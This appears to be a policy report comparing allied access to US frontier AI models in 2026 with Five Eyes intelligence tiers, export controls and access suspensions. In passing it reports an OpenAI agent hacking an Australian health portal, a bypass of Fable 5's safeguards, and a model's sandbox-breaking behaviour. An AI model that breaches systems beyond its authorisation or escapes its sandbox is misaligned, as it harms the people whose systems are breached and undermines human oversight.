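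OpenAI sent the notice to an email address where the public can report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, found it about 36 hours later, during a daily check. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and informed the Australian Signals Directorate that day. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator nine days after OpenAI's email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was "deeply disappointed" by OpenAI's delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), but he also wanted investigators to find out why government systems had missed the intrusion.

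Kwon told a parliamentary inquiry in October that OpenAI had waited to understand more of the facts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. He apologised, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes his conclusion that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". By then, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

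The company broke no reporting rule because none existed. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they could decide whether to notify the authorities, and US law imposes no general duty to report dangerous AI behaviour either. Both companies said they would welcome such a duty.

A duty to report within 48 hours of discovery would have brought the notice forward by about four weeks. But only better monitoring could have shortened the 54 days OpenAI took to notice what its agent had done. OpenAI has since begun to monitor models in training in real time, with an alarm if they misuse the internet. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that this monitoring allowed the company to alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. This suggests that fast reporting is feasible, although the company was under intense public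 scrutiny at the time.

A named contact would also have helped. The 1946 partners had liaison officials in each other's capitals, and it was clear who handled signals intelligence. An AI agreement could require each supplier and partner government to keep a duty officer who can receive a report at any hour and pass it to the agencies that need it. That would have dealt with both the Australian part of the delay and OpenAI's choice of mailbox.

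Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the inquiry committee's early advice to the prime minister called for independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. The advice went beyond reporting by also calling for Australia's security agencies to receive early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia. This condition would give Australia a direct claim on access, which it has so far lacked.

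On 10 November the Australian government announced that it would require frontier AI companies operating in the country to allow independent evaluation and report incidents promptly, with a new regulator to enforce the rules. It also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of AI-related cyber risks. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes, however, that the review only asks officials to consider reporting deadlines and creates no duty or start date. The government intends to legislate in 2027.

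The committee's final report describes evaluators with "employee-like access" to a company's systems and activities, according to *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman. Their position is close to that of the liaison officials of 1946. Companies that train abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. Australia could then rely on findings from the British or American institutes, provided they had access themselves. That is not certain, as the September request to withhold models from Britain's AISI shows.

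The committee also recommends that regulators be barred from basing penalties on information that a company had to disclose about possible unauthorised activity, although they could still investigate independently and punish what they found. An allied access agreement would need a similar protection for partner governments that report incidents. If a partner expected to lose access, as Australia did in 1948, the moment it reported a stolen login or a missing copy of the weights, its officials would have a strong reason to wait until they were certain. OpenAI explained its own delay in the same way.

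## Who is admitted, and how the outer tiers are drawn

Norway has been a third party since 1952. Good security and a long record of cooperation have not been enough to get a state into the Five Eyes, which last admitted members in 1956. The United States and its AI companies have drawn several sets of tiers for AI since January 2025. All overlap with the Five Eyes, but none has the same boundary.

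### Grades of intelligence partner

Second parties share intelligence by default, with some exceptions. A third party receives only what its own agreement with the NSA or another member covers, usually intelligence on particular targets. In return, it may offer access to a cable or a listening site, and the NSA may supply equipment or money. A list that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 named 33 third parties, including Germany, Japan, Ethiopia and Pakistan, so it is hard to tell from the label how close a relationship is.

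Third parties also have less protection against spying by their partner. According to another leaked document, the NSA could target the communications of most third parties, and often did. Second parties generally expect not to be targets, although President Obama said in 2014 that there was "no country where we have a no-spy agreement".

Some third parties also belong to larger groups. The Nine Eyes are the five members plus Denmark, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Fourteen Eyes, formally called SIGINT Seniors Europe, add Belgium, Germany, Italy, Spain and Sweden. That group began in 1982 with nine members, who mainly shared intelligence on the Soviet military, and later grew to fourteen as its work shifted towards terrorism. A similar Pacific group, founded in 2005, brought the Five Eyes together with France, India, Singapore, South Korea and Thailand. Membership of either group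 lets a state share intelligence on agreed subjects but does not make it a second party.

France also has its own arrangement. Its foreign intelligence service, the DGSE, began talks on closer cooperation with the American and British agencies in November 2006, and in 2011 it signed a memorandum with the NSA on exchanging data. Documents from Snowden revealed a secret agreement, codenamed Lustre, under which France and the Five Eyes share signals intelligence. Between December 2012 and 8 January 2013, French agencies gave the NSA more than 70 million metadata records, which show who contacted whom and when, but not what they said.

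The Lustre agreement shows that a state can exchange substantial intelligence with the Five Eyes without joining them. An AI supplier could make a similar deal, for example by giving a French cyber agency one restricted model for one purpose. Such a deal would be easier to reach than membership, because the supplier would not have to decide in advance what access France should get to every later model.

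### Why the core has stayed at five

Japan, South Korea, India and Germany are the states most often mentioned as possible members. In 2021 the US House Armed Services Committee asked the Director of National Intelligence to assess the benefits and risks of expanding the Five Eyes to include them. The committee reasoned that the main threats now came from China and Russia and that the five should extend their trust to other democracies, but the group has not expanded since.

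The best-documented obstacle to admission is the question of whether members may spy on each other. According to press accounts, the United States considered admitting France in about 2009. President Nicolas Sarkozy wanted the same status as the existing members, including a promise that the two countries would not spy on each other. The head of the NSA reportedly approved, but the CIA objected and President Obama refused. Germany asked for a similar promise in 2013, after reports that the NSA had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone, but did not get one.

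Japan's documented problem is security. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that Chinese military hackers had penetrated Japan's classified defence networks, and that American officials had warned Tokyo that weak networks could slow data sharing. Japan has since extended its security clearance system. The warning concerned military data, not Five Eyes membership, so it is only indirect evidence of why Japan is outside the group.

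No published decision by the five governments cites the other common explanations, such as the members' shared language and legal traditions, India's military ties with Russia, or South Korea's disputes with Japan. Each is plausible but remains conjecture. Another possible reason is that second parties to UKUSA share by default, so a new member would immediately gain access to a great deal of intelligence from the United States and the other four members. The United States can get much of what it wants from Japan or Germany through narrower agreements without taking that risk.

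This reason applies less to AI. A supplier can give a new partner one model, watch how the partner uses it and then decide about the next, so admission does not have to be a single large step. The documented obstacles could still matter, especially network security. But a partner that only sends requests to a model in an American data centre would pose a smaller risk to the supplier's secrets than a new second party would.

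### The diffusion rule of January 2025

The first formal set of tiers for AI came from the US Commerce Department in the last week of the Biden administration. Its interim final rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) revised the export controls on advanced AI chips and added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. According to a law firm's summary (Mayer Brown, 2025), it required export licences for most countries and set security conditions for receiving the most advanced technology.

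The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies and partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies based there could buy chips almost freely. Most of the world was in a middle tier, where each country could import the equivalent of roughly 50,000 advanced chips, with larger amounts for approved companies. The bottom tier contained China, Russia and other states under an American arms embargo.

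The control on weights applied only to closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold meant to cover only the largest. Companies from the top tier could receive these weights without a licence, but an application to send them elsewhere would normally fail. The control did not stop foreign customers from sending requests to a model in an American data centre. The American restrictions of June 2026 were much broader in this respect, since they stopped foreigners from using two models at all.

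The top tier consisted of the Fourteen Eyes, which include all of the Five Eyes, plus Finland, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. This overlap does not show that officials started from the intelligence groups. Many of the same states have strict export controls and advanced technology industries, which matter more than intelligence ties if the aim is to keep chips out of China. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so it could hardly be left out.

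The rule divided other alliances. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier. Poland and the Baltic states, all NATO members, were in the middle tier, as were Israel, Singapore and India. A middle-tier government could double its allowance of chips by signing an agreement with Washington that aligned its export controls and technology security with American policy. Third parties to the Five Eyes have never had such a visible way to improve their position.

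The Trump administration abandoned the rule two days before the compliance date. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier. The Commerce Department told its officials not to enforce the rule. It planned to publish a formal notice and later a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

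The control on weights was therefore never tested. The rule would have permitted American developers to send their best models to all 18 partners but not required it, and nobody knows whether they would have done so. An ally could at least check its status on the list, which became much harder under the arrangements that followed.

### Mythos, country by country

In April 2026 Anthropic made its Mythos Preview model available to the American and British governments and about 50 organisations, most of them American, according to Information Age. The model is especially good at finding flaws in software. Among the other Five Eyes members, Australian agencies reportedly got a briefing but no access, and Canada and New Zealand were not in the first group either.

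Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries, would join. The company did not name the countries. Hindustan Times' *India joins global cyber elite as Anthropic expands ultra-powerful ‘Mythos’ AI* repeats a list from the Financial Times:

- Canada, Australia and New Zealand
- France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium and Sweden
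- India, Japan and South Korea.

That makes 14 countries. The company's total may also include the United States and Britain, or countries that nobody has reported.

Canada, Australia and New Zealand gained access in the same round as eleven states outside the Five Eyes. According to the United States Studies Centre, Australia gained access two months after the model's release. Five Eyes membership did not get Australia access any sooner than Japan or Switzerland.

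Anthropic said it chose the new organisations because a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model.

Admission to the Five Eyes works very differently. A state joins UKUSA through its signals intelligence agency, and the members decide who inside each government may see the material. Anthropic chose organisations, and their countries came in with them. The reported participants include the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix, and the Belgium-based Swift and Euroclear, which run financial systems used around the world. Belgium's place on the list may owe more to those two companies than to its intelligence relationship with the United States.

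Selecting by exposure makes sense for cyber defence. A flaw in Swift's software could harm American banks whether or not Belgium is a close ally. But this approach leaves a government uncertain about its own position. Australia could have several power companies in the programme and still lack a model for its intelligence analysts. The published figures also give no breakdown by country, so two states on the list may have very different amounts of access.

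Being on the list did not guarantee access to the model either. The European Union's cyber security agency, ENISA, was reportedly part of the June expansion, but Axios found that the European Commission was still negotiating for access to Mythos at the start of July. The Commission already had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber by then.

Anthropic did not intend these tiers to last. It expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, and thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations would eventually need such tools. Early access is valuable because it gives defenders time to fix their software before attackers have similar models. A place in the first Mythos group could therefore lose most of its value within a year, whereas the five members of UKUSA have kept their status for 70 years.

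A country's position could change quickly with later models. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a British minister telling the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with both Mythos and Fable before release. In September, AISI did not get Mythos 5.1, which had relaxed safeguards, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. ENISA did not have it either, so Britain had lost the lead it held in April.

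The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, who called the episode "just the start of what is to come". He thinks Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Washington's reported reversal in October suggests AISI had not permanently lost its place.

### The White House's trusted partners

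The "trusted partners" of the June executive order form another tier. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* says that membership may be one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America, and that people outside the administration are confused about the programme.

The list seems to consist mainly of companies. An allied country's bank might qualify because American banks depend on it, even if the country's cyber agency does not. Because the list is secret, outsiders cannot check whether the White House favours the Five Eyes. If the list included several Australian and British organisations but no French or Japanese ones, that would be the strongest evidence yet of a Five Eyes tier.

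The administration's public actions do not suggest such a preference. The June ban on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 applied even to allied cyber defenders, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), and GPT-5.6 went first to approved American organisations. Both decisions mainly separated the United States from everyone else.

### OpenAI's access for NATO

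OpenAI drew its outer tier partly around a different alliance, NATO. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, published on 17 November 2026, announced work with the NATO Communications and Information Agency, which runs and protects much of the alliance's technology. Through its Daybreak programme, OpenAI gives staff at NATO's core institutions access to advanced cyber security models for reviewing software, investigating suspicious activity and testing repairs.

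NATO had used as many as 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) in a month, counting both requests and answers. The figure suggests regular use on large amounts of material, but it does not show how many flaws NATO found or which models it used.

Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI also supported Crossed Swords, a cyber exercise in which participants built AI agents and tested them in simulated operations. The company already worked with ENISA and national cyber agencies in France, Germany and Poland. Ukraine, which is not a NATO member, uses OpenAI's tools to protect civilian infrastructure.

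The arrangement crosses several older boundaries. Poland was in the middle tier of the diffusion rule and is outside the Fourteen Eyes, yet its cyber agency was among OpenAI's partners. Australia and New Zealand are not in NATO, so this agreement gave them no access, though OpenAI could admit them separately. Access for NATO's own institutions also does not give every member government the same models for national use.

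NATO also looks more like a customer of OpenAI than a partner in a common enterprise. The agency's head, Dylan Browne, said it would study its use of tokens to control costs, compare competing products and make better purchasing decisions. A second party in UKUSA does not usually choose among rival suppliers of intelligence. Being able to choose among AI suppliers could protect NATO if one company raised its price, but not if Washington restricted all American models at once.

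### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists seven founding signatories in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 the initiative had 25. The AI Opportunity Statement, a separate 2026 document, had 35 signatories.

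The initiative thus more than tripled in eight months, while UKUSA took ten years to grow from two members to five and then stopped. Pax Silica can grow quickly because its members do not have to share their most sensitive secrets, and each new country may bring minerals, factories or money. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) names members as varied as Argentina, Kazakhstan, Norway and the Philippines, but does not name Canada or New Zealand. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists Canada, Taiwan and the European Union as guests.

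Ten participants signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text and the State Department's announcement. Canada and New Zealand were the only Five Eyes members that did not sign, and the announcement gives no reason for their absence. None of the seven signatories from outside the Five Eyes belongs to the Fourteen Eyes, although A News reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later.

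The declaration commits its signatories to a shared understanding of which technologies and infrastructure they need to protect. Its definition of sensitive technologies covers software and knowledge whose theft or illicit transfer would give a hostile state a meaningful military or intelligence advantage. Model weights would fit that definition, though the declaration does not mention them. The declaration only recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", and it does so in the preamble, which creates no duty to supply anything.

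In effect, the signatories have accepted a general security principle before receiving any promise about models. One planned working group covers security and resilience and another covers AI adoption, so the signatories could eventually connect the two. India and the United Arab Emirates would then be part of the discussion from the start, while Canada would have to join later or negotiate separately.

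### Whether AI access has followed the Five Eyes boundary

The table compares selected states. The intelligence column gives the closest group each state is known to belong to, and uses the leaked NSA list for third parties outside the Fourteen Eyes. The Mythos Preview column covers countries reported by June 2026 and may be incomplete.

| State | Signals intelligence | Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Mythos Preview | San Francisco Declaration |
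|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Second party | Top tier | Government in first group | Signed |
| Australia | Second party | Top tier | June | Signed |
| Canada | Second party | Top tier | June | Not among the first ten |
| New Zealand | Second party | Top tier | June | Not among the first ten |
| France | Nine Eyes; Lustre | Top tier | June | Not among the first ten |
| Norway | Nine Eyes | Top tier | Not reported | Not among the first ten |
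| Germany | Fourteen Eyes | Top tier | June | Expected to follow |
| Japan, South Korea | Third party | Top tier | June | Signed |
| India | Third party | Middle tier | June | Signed |
| Israel, Singapore, United Arab Emirates | Third party | Middle tier | Not reported | Signed |
| Poland | Third party | Middle tier | Not reported | Not among the first ten |
| Switzerland | Not on the leaked list | Middle tier | June | Not among the first ten |
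| Qatar | Not on the leaked list | Middle tier | Not reported | Signed |

AI access has not followed the Five Eyes boundary in any case with a known list. If it had, the four partners would have gained or lost access together, and at different times from other states. The diffusion rule put the four partners in a tier with 14 others. Britain entered the first Mythos group alone, and the other three were admitted with eleven non-members. The June suspension applied to all four partners and to everyone else.

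Wider groups fit the reported Mythos list for June somewhat better. Ten of the twelve Fourteen Eyes members other than the United States and Britain appear on it. The missing two, Denmark and Norway, could be among the countries that the press did not name. But the list also includes India, Japan, South Korea and Switzerland, so it could just reflect where large infrastructure companies and software suppliers are.

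Britain has the strongest claim to special treatment, as it had Mythos before any other ally. That early access may have had more to do with AISI, which had tested dozens of models and could tell Anthropic something useful about the new one, than with the intelligence partnership. Canada, Australia and New Zealand had to wait, which supports this explanation, because they have the same status as Britain under UKUSA but much smaller testing bodies or none.

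The comparison is seriously limited because it shows when organisations in a country first got a model, but not how many got it, how much they could use it or which safeguards the supplier relaxed. An Australian intelligence agency might have had much better terms than a Swiss company that joined on the same day. Any special treatment would have to be in those terms, because the published lists of countries do not show it.

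### Proposals for a fixed allied tier

Allies began asking for a more dependable arrangement when Washington suspended access in June, and Britain first sought an exemption for itself. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that Downing Street spent a weekend pressing the White House to restore British access, and that Washington reportedly put the chance of success at "zero". The United States Studies Centre later described a broader reported request to give a list of approved countries access to future models.

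An exemption from one ban would have restored two models to Britain, but a standing list would have to specify who could join, which models it covered and whether the United States could remove a country. No published version of the British proposal answers those questions, so there is no way to tell whether Britain had the Five Eyes or a larger group in mind.

European leaders took up the idea at the G7 summit in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June. After talks on a "trusted partners" scheme, French President Emmanuel Macron said he expected progress in the following weeks, according to Reuters' *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026). Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that the scheme is meant to strengthen cyber defence against rivals such as China.

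In The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026), Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argues that Europe and the United States both gain if Europeans can safely use the best models, because the two use each other's technology and have connected financial systems. Her argument resembles Anthropic's reason for admitting Swift and Euroclear. It supports access for organisations whose failure would hurt Americans, but would do little for a country with few such organisations, such as New Zealand.

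A tier based on the G7 would also leave out Australia and New Zealand and bring in France, Germany, Italy and Japan. The sources do not establish that the leaders meant to limit the scheme to the G7. Five days after the summit, *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (Chandler, 2026) reported that European and American officials had discussed the idea but that Washington had made no commitments. The United States then lifted the restrictions for everyone, which removed the immediate problem without creating a list.

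Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, has come closest to proposing a Five Eyes tier. HeadTopics reports that she wants Australia to have priority access to the most capable American tools, and that she thinks the administration was wrong to withhold Mythos from intelligence partners the United States relies on. She also wants a unified "Western stack" of software. The article is less reliable on the background, because it seems to treat Anthropic's own decision to limit Mythos Preview in April and the government's ban on two later models in June as one event.

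Trahan sits on the House Energy and Commerce Committee and works with a Republican, Jay Obernolte, on AI legislation. She thinks the administration's position could shift now that Democrats have won a majority in Congress. Her support gives allies someone to work with in Washington, but she voiced it to a journalist and did not present a bill. A statute could create a firmer right than the executive order does, but it would have to get past a president who has so far preferred to decide case by case, or wait for the next president.

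The United States Studies Centre wants priority for trusted allies, but also suggests tiers based on the user. The most powerful models would go only to national security agencies or to vetted organisations that use them for defence, as OpenAI already varies access to GPT-5.5-Cyber by user and purpose. Tiers based on the user would address the main weakness of a list of countries, which is that a trusted state also contains careless companies and criminals.

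The two approaches could work together. Under UKUSA, a state's membership makes its officials eligible, but each official still needs a clearance and a reason to see the material. An AI agreement could likewise list the eligible states and let each one nominate organisations, which the supplier would check against published security conditions. Japan or Germany could join the list without becoming a second party, because listing them would not oblige the supplier to give them any other access.

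## How access is suspended and restored

The 1946 agreement allowed either side to terminate it completely by giving notice, but neither has. When Five Eyes partners quarrel, they withhold particular kinds of intelligence, sometimes for a week and in one case for more than 20 years. In 2026 the United States twice interrupted allied access to AI models, and both times the interruption began to ease within weeks.

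### New Zealand after 1985

In July 1984 New Zealand elected a Labour government that had promised to keep nuclear weapons out of the country's ports. The US Navy would neither confirm nor deny that a particular ship carried them. In February 1985 Prime Minister David Lange's government turned away the destroyer USS *Buchanan*. Within weeks Washington cancelled joint exercises and cut the intelligence it gave New Zealand. In August 1986 Washington suspended its obligation to defend New Zealand under ANZUS, the 1951 security treaty between Australia, New Zealand and the United States.

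The armed forces lost the most, including access to American military intelligence, exercises and training. Britain, Australia and Canada kept sharing their own intelligence, but under originator control they could not pass on American material without permission.

Signals intelligence sharing was cut much less. The New Zealand journalist Nicky Hager, who interviewed intelligence staff for his 1996 book *Secret Power*, concluded that the GCSB's work with its UKUSA partners carried on largely as before. New Zealand opened a satellite interception station at Waihopai in 1989. The United States had reason to continue this work because New Zealand's regional coverage was hard to replace. However, Hager's sources were anonymous, and the size of the cut remains secret.

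Relations improved after New Zealand sent special forces to Afghanistan in 2001. According to American diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks published in 2010, intelligence cooperation fully resumed in August 2009, more than 24 years after the dispute over the ship. New Zealand kept its 1987 law against nuclear weapons and nuclear-powered ships, which is still in force. It regained access to American secrets because the United States came to care more about other things, whereas Australia had regained access after 1948 partly by fixing the security problem that had led to its suspension.

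### Interruptions in 2025

The United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine in early March 2025, days after President Trump and President Zelensky argued on camera at the White House. CIA Director John Ratcliffe confirmed the pause on 5 March. British newspapers reported that Washington had also told Britain not to pass American material to Ukraine. Sharing resumed on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

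Ukraine is not a Five Eyes member, but its case involved a private company, much as the AI disputes did. The American satellite company Maxar supplied images to Ukraine through a US government programme. During the pause, the US government suspended Ukrainian accounts in that programme, although Maxar still had the images and could have sent them. Maxar confirmed that the users had lost access.

In August 2025 CBS News reported, citing its sources, that Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, had signed a memo on 20 July restricting intelligence about the Russia–Ukraine peace talks. The memo reportedly told American agencies not to share it with any foreign government, including the other four Five Eyes members. It apparently did not restrict sharing of the military intelligence that helped Ukraine to fight.

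CNN reported in November that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence with the United States on boats suspected of carrying drugs in the Caribbean. Britain had previously helped the US Coast Guard intercept such boats, but in September American forces began destroying them and killing the people on board. British officials reportedly thought the strikes were illegal and did not want to be complicit. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the story false, and the British government declined to discuss intelligence matters.

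In each of these cases a government could act alone and almost immediately, because it already held what it was withholding. The consequences were very unequal. The United States lost little by keeping its knowledge of the peace talks from its partners, while Ukraine lost warning and targeting information in the middle of a war. Britain risked annoying a partner that supplies most of its high-value intelligence, which may explain why it reportedly stopped only one narrow flow and did not announce it. Even a smaller partner can withhold the intelligence it produces, but an ally that only uses American AI models cannot respond to a cut-off in kind.

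### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to all customers, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing.

The US government's order arrived at 5:21 pm in Washington on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), when it was 10:21 pm in London and early Saturday morning in Canberra. The order told the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign-national employees. It did not explain the security concern in detail.

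Americans could legally have kept using both models, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off access for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it. Anthropic's other models stayed available. Going by the wording of Anthropic's statement, allied organisations that already had the older Mythos Preview should have been able to keep using it.

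The order rested on export control law. RUSI quotes it as referring to "emerging and foundational technologies", a category in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that act, the Commerce Department can impose an interim control by informing one company that it needs a licence, without first publishing a rule. *Fable 5 & Mythos Hit US Export Controls* (2026), a guide for businesses by the consultancy Digital Applied, identifies the order as such an "is informed" letter and as the first use of the act against a commercial AI model. So in principle, Anthropic could have applied for a licence to serve a particular allied agency. Britain's attempt to get an exemption that weekend suggests that Washington was unwilling to grant one.

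The table shows how access to the two models changed.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | All | A small group of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | The order arrives | None | None |
| 26 June | Washington approves a partial return | None | More than 100 US companies and institutions |
| 30 June | Washington lifts the controls on both models | None until the next day | Selected US organisations |
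| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | Users worldwide | Selected US organisations |
| 21 August | Anthropic adds Mythos 5 to a security product | Users worldwide | Business customers receive scan results, without direct use |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases version 5.2 of both models | Users worldwide, with Fable 5.2 also available | Vetted organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2 |

### When allied users regained the models

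Users in allied countries regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after the order, at the same time as Americans. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to restore access on the large American cloud services as quickly as possible, so customers of those services may have waited slightly longer.

Access to Mythos 5 was restored differently. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it could give the model to "certain trusted partners", according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. All of them were US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, according to the company's description, quoted by DW. A Reuters report carried by Hiru News adds that they included many of the largest US companies.

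Four days later the government lifted the export controls on both models, which removed the legal bar to serving foreign customers. Anthropic did not restore its foreign partners' access to Mythos 5 that week, however, and said it was still coordinating with the government to expand access to the wider group in Glasswing. Allied organisations were therefore still waiting, now on an informal understanding whose terms nobody had published.

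They gained part of what they wanted on 21 August, when Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code through a product called Claude Security. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but cannot give the model other instructions. Anthropic considers this much safer than direct access because customers cannot ask the model for an attack. The announcement sets no nationality condition, but it says Anthropic was working with the US government to arrange further direct access through Glasswing.

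Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, again only to US organisations. The company then widened its Cyber Verification Program, through which security teams can apply for models with fewer safeguards. By the time it released version 5.2 on 9 November, 150 days after the order, applicants could apply for Mythos itself. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, lists the model as available to "vetted organizations" and does not mention nationality.

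The date when the first allied organisation regained direct use of Mythos 5 is not public, and it is unclear how many foreign applicants Anthropic has accepted since. Some allied defenders may still lack Mythos because they have not applied or passed the checks, though the version they had lost was out of date by November.

How much the delay hurt allies depends on which other models they could use. Anthropic tested several models on 1,829 known software flaws to see how many each could find again. Mythos 5.1 found 78.3%, slightly fewer than the 81.3% found by Opus 5.5, a more widely available model that Anthropic tested with its safeguards off. An ally whose security teams could use Opus 5.5 with reduced safeguards may therefore have lost little by not having Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking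 behavior* (2026) also quotes an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, who said version 5.2 had roughly doubled 5.1's results in Mozilla's searches for flaws. Lacking one version can therefore make almost no difference, or it can mean a defender finds only about half as many flaws.

### OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 to Americans first

On 26 June, the day selected American organisations regained access to Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers, at the US government's request. All of these customers were in the United States, according to *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP published in Digital Journal.

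Allied users did not lose anything they already had, so this was a delay, not a suspension. It was also easier for Washington to arrange, because there was no published order for an ally to dispute and no existing customers complained that a working service had disappeared. Britain's AISI eventually tested a version of GPT-5.6.

An agreement that protected allies only against suspension would not have helped them with GPT-5.6. Allies would also need a promise about new models, such as a maximum delay between when the first American customer gets access and when the first allied customer does.

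### The reason for the June order and its breadth

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Engadget says officials were reportedly also worried that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5.

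If that report is accurate, the government had good reason to act quickly. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic describes it as better at finding and exploiting flaws than almost any human expert. Officials may not have known which accounts the group was using, and a complete stop would have given them time to find out. Governments also cannot always publish the evidence for such a concern.

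The case for suspending Fable 5 is weaker. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. It also reported that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had examined the safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and its account of CAISI's view is second-hand. But others can easily repeat the comparison with other models, and the government has not published a rebuttal.

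Even if the bypass was dangerous, restricting access by nationality was a poor way to limit the danger. An American could have used the bypass as easily as a Canadian, and a Chinese group with a stolen American login would not have identified itself as foreign. The restriction was probably based on nationality because it relied on export controls. These cover transfers of controlled technology to foreigners, including those inside the United States, but do not give the Commerce Department a general power to withdraw a product from Americans.

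The order also covered allied testers who had just worked on the problem. Before the launch, AISI, the US government, private specialists and Anthropic staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. Suspending allied testers made it harder to find other bypasses.

An immediate exemption for every Australian or British user would have been hard to apply because nationality is difficult to check, but an exemption for named institutions would have avoided that problem. By 26 June the government was approving organisations individually, and it could have added AISI or an allied cyber agency to the list. It approved only American organisations, which is the strongest evidence that the restriction on allies was broader than security required, at least in its last days.

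RUSI places the order within a longer dispute between Anthropic and Washington over military uses of Anthropic's models, during which the government had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. It sees Anthropic as a public example of the control the government could exert. This may be right, but the dispute and a reported bypass could both have influenced the decision, and the public evidence does not show how much each contributed.

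Anthropic objected that one narrow bypass should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it has since begun drafting a scale for judging how serious a bypass is. The draft uses four criteria:

- how far the bypass takes a user beyond tools that are already available
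- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
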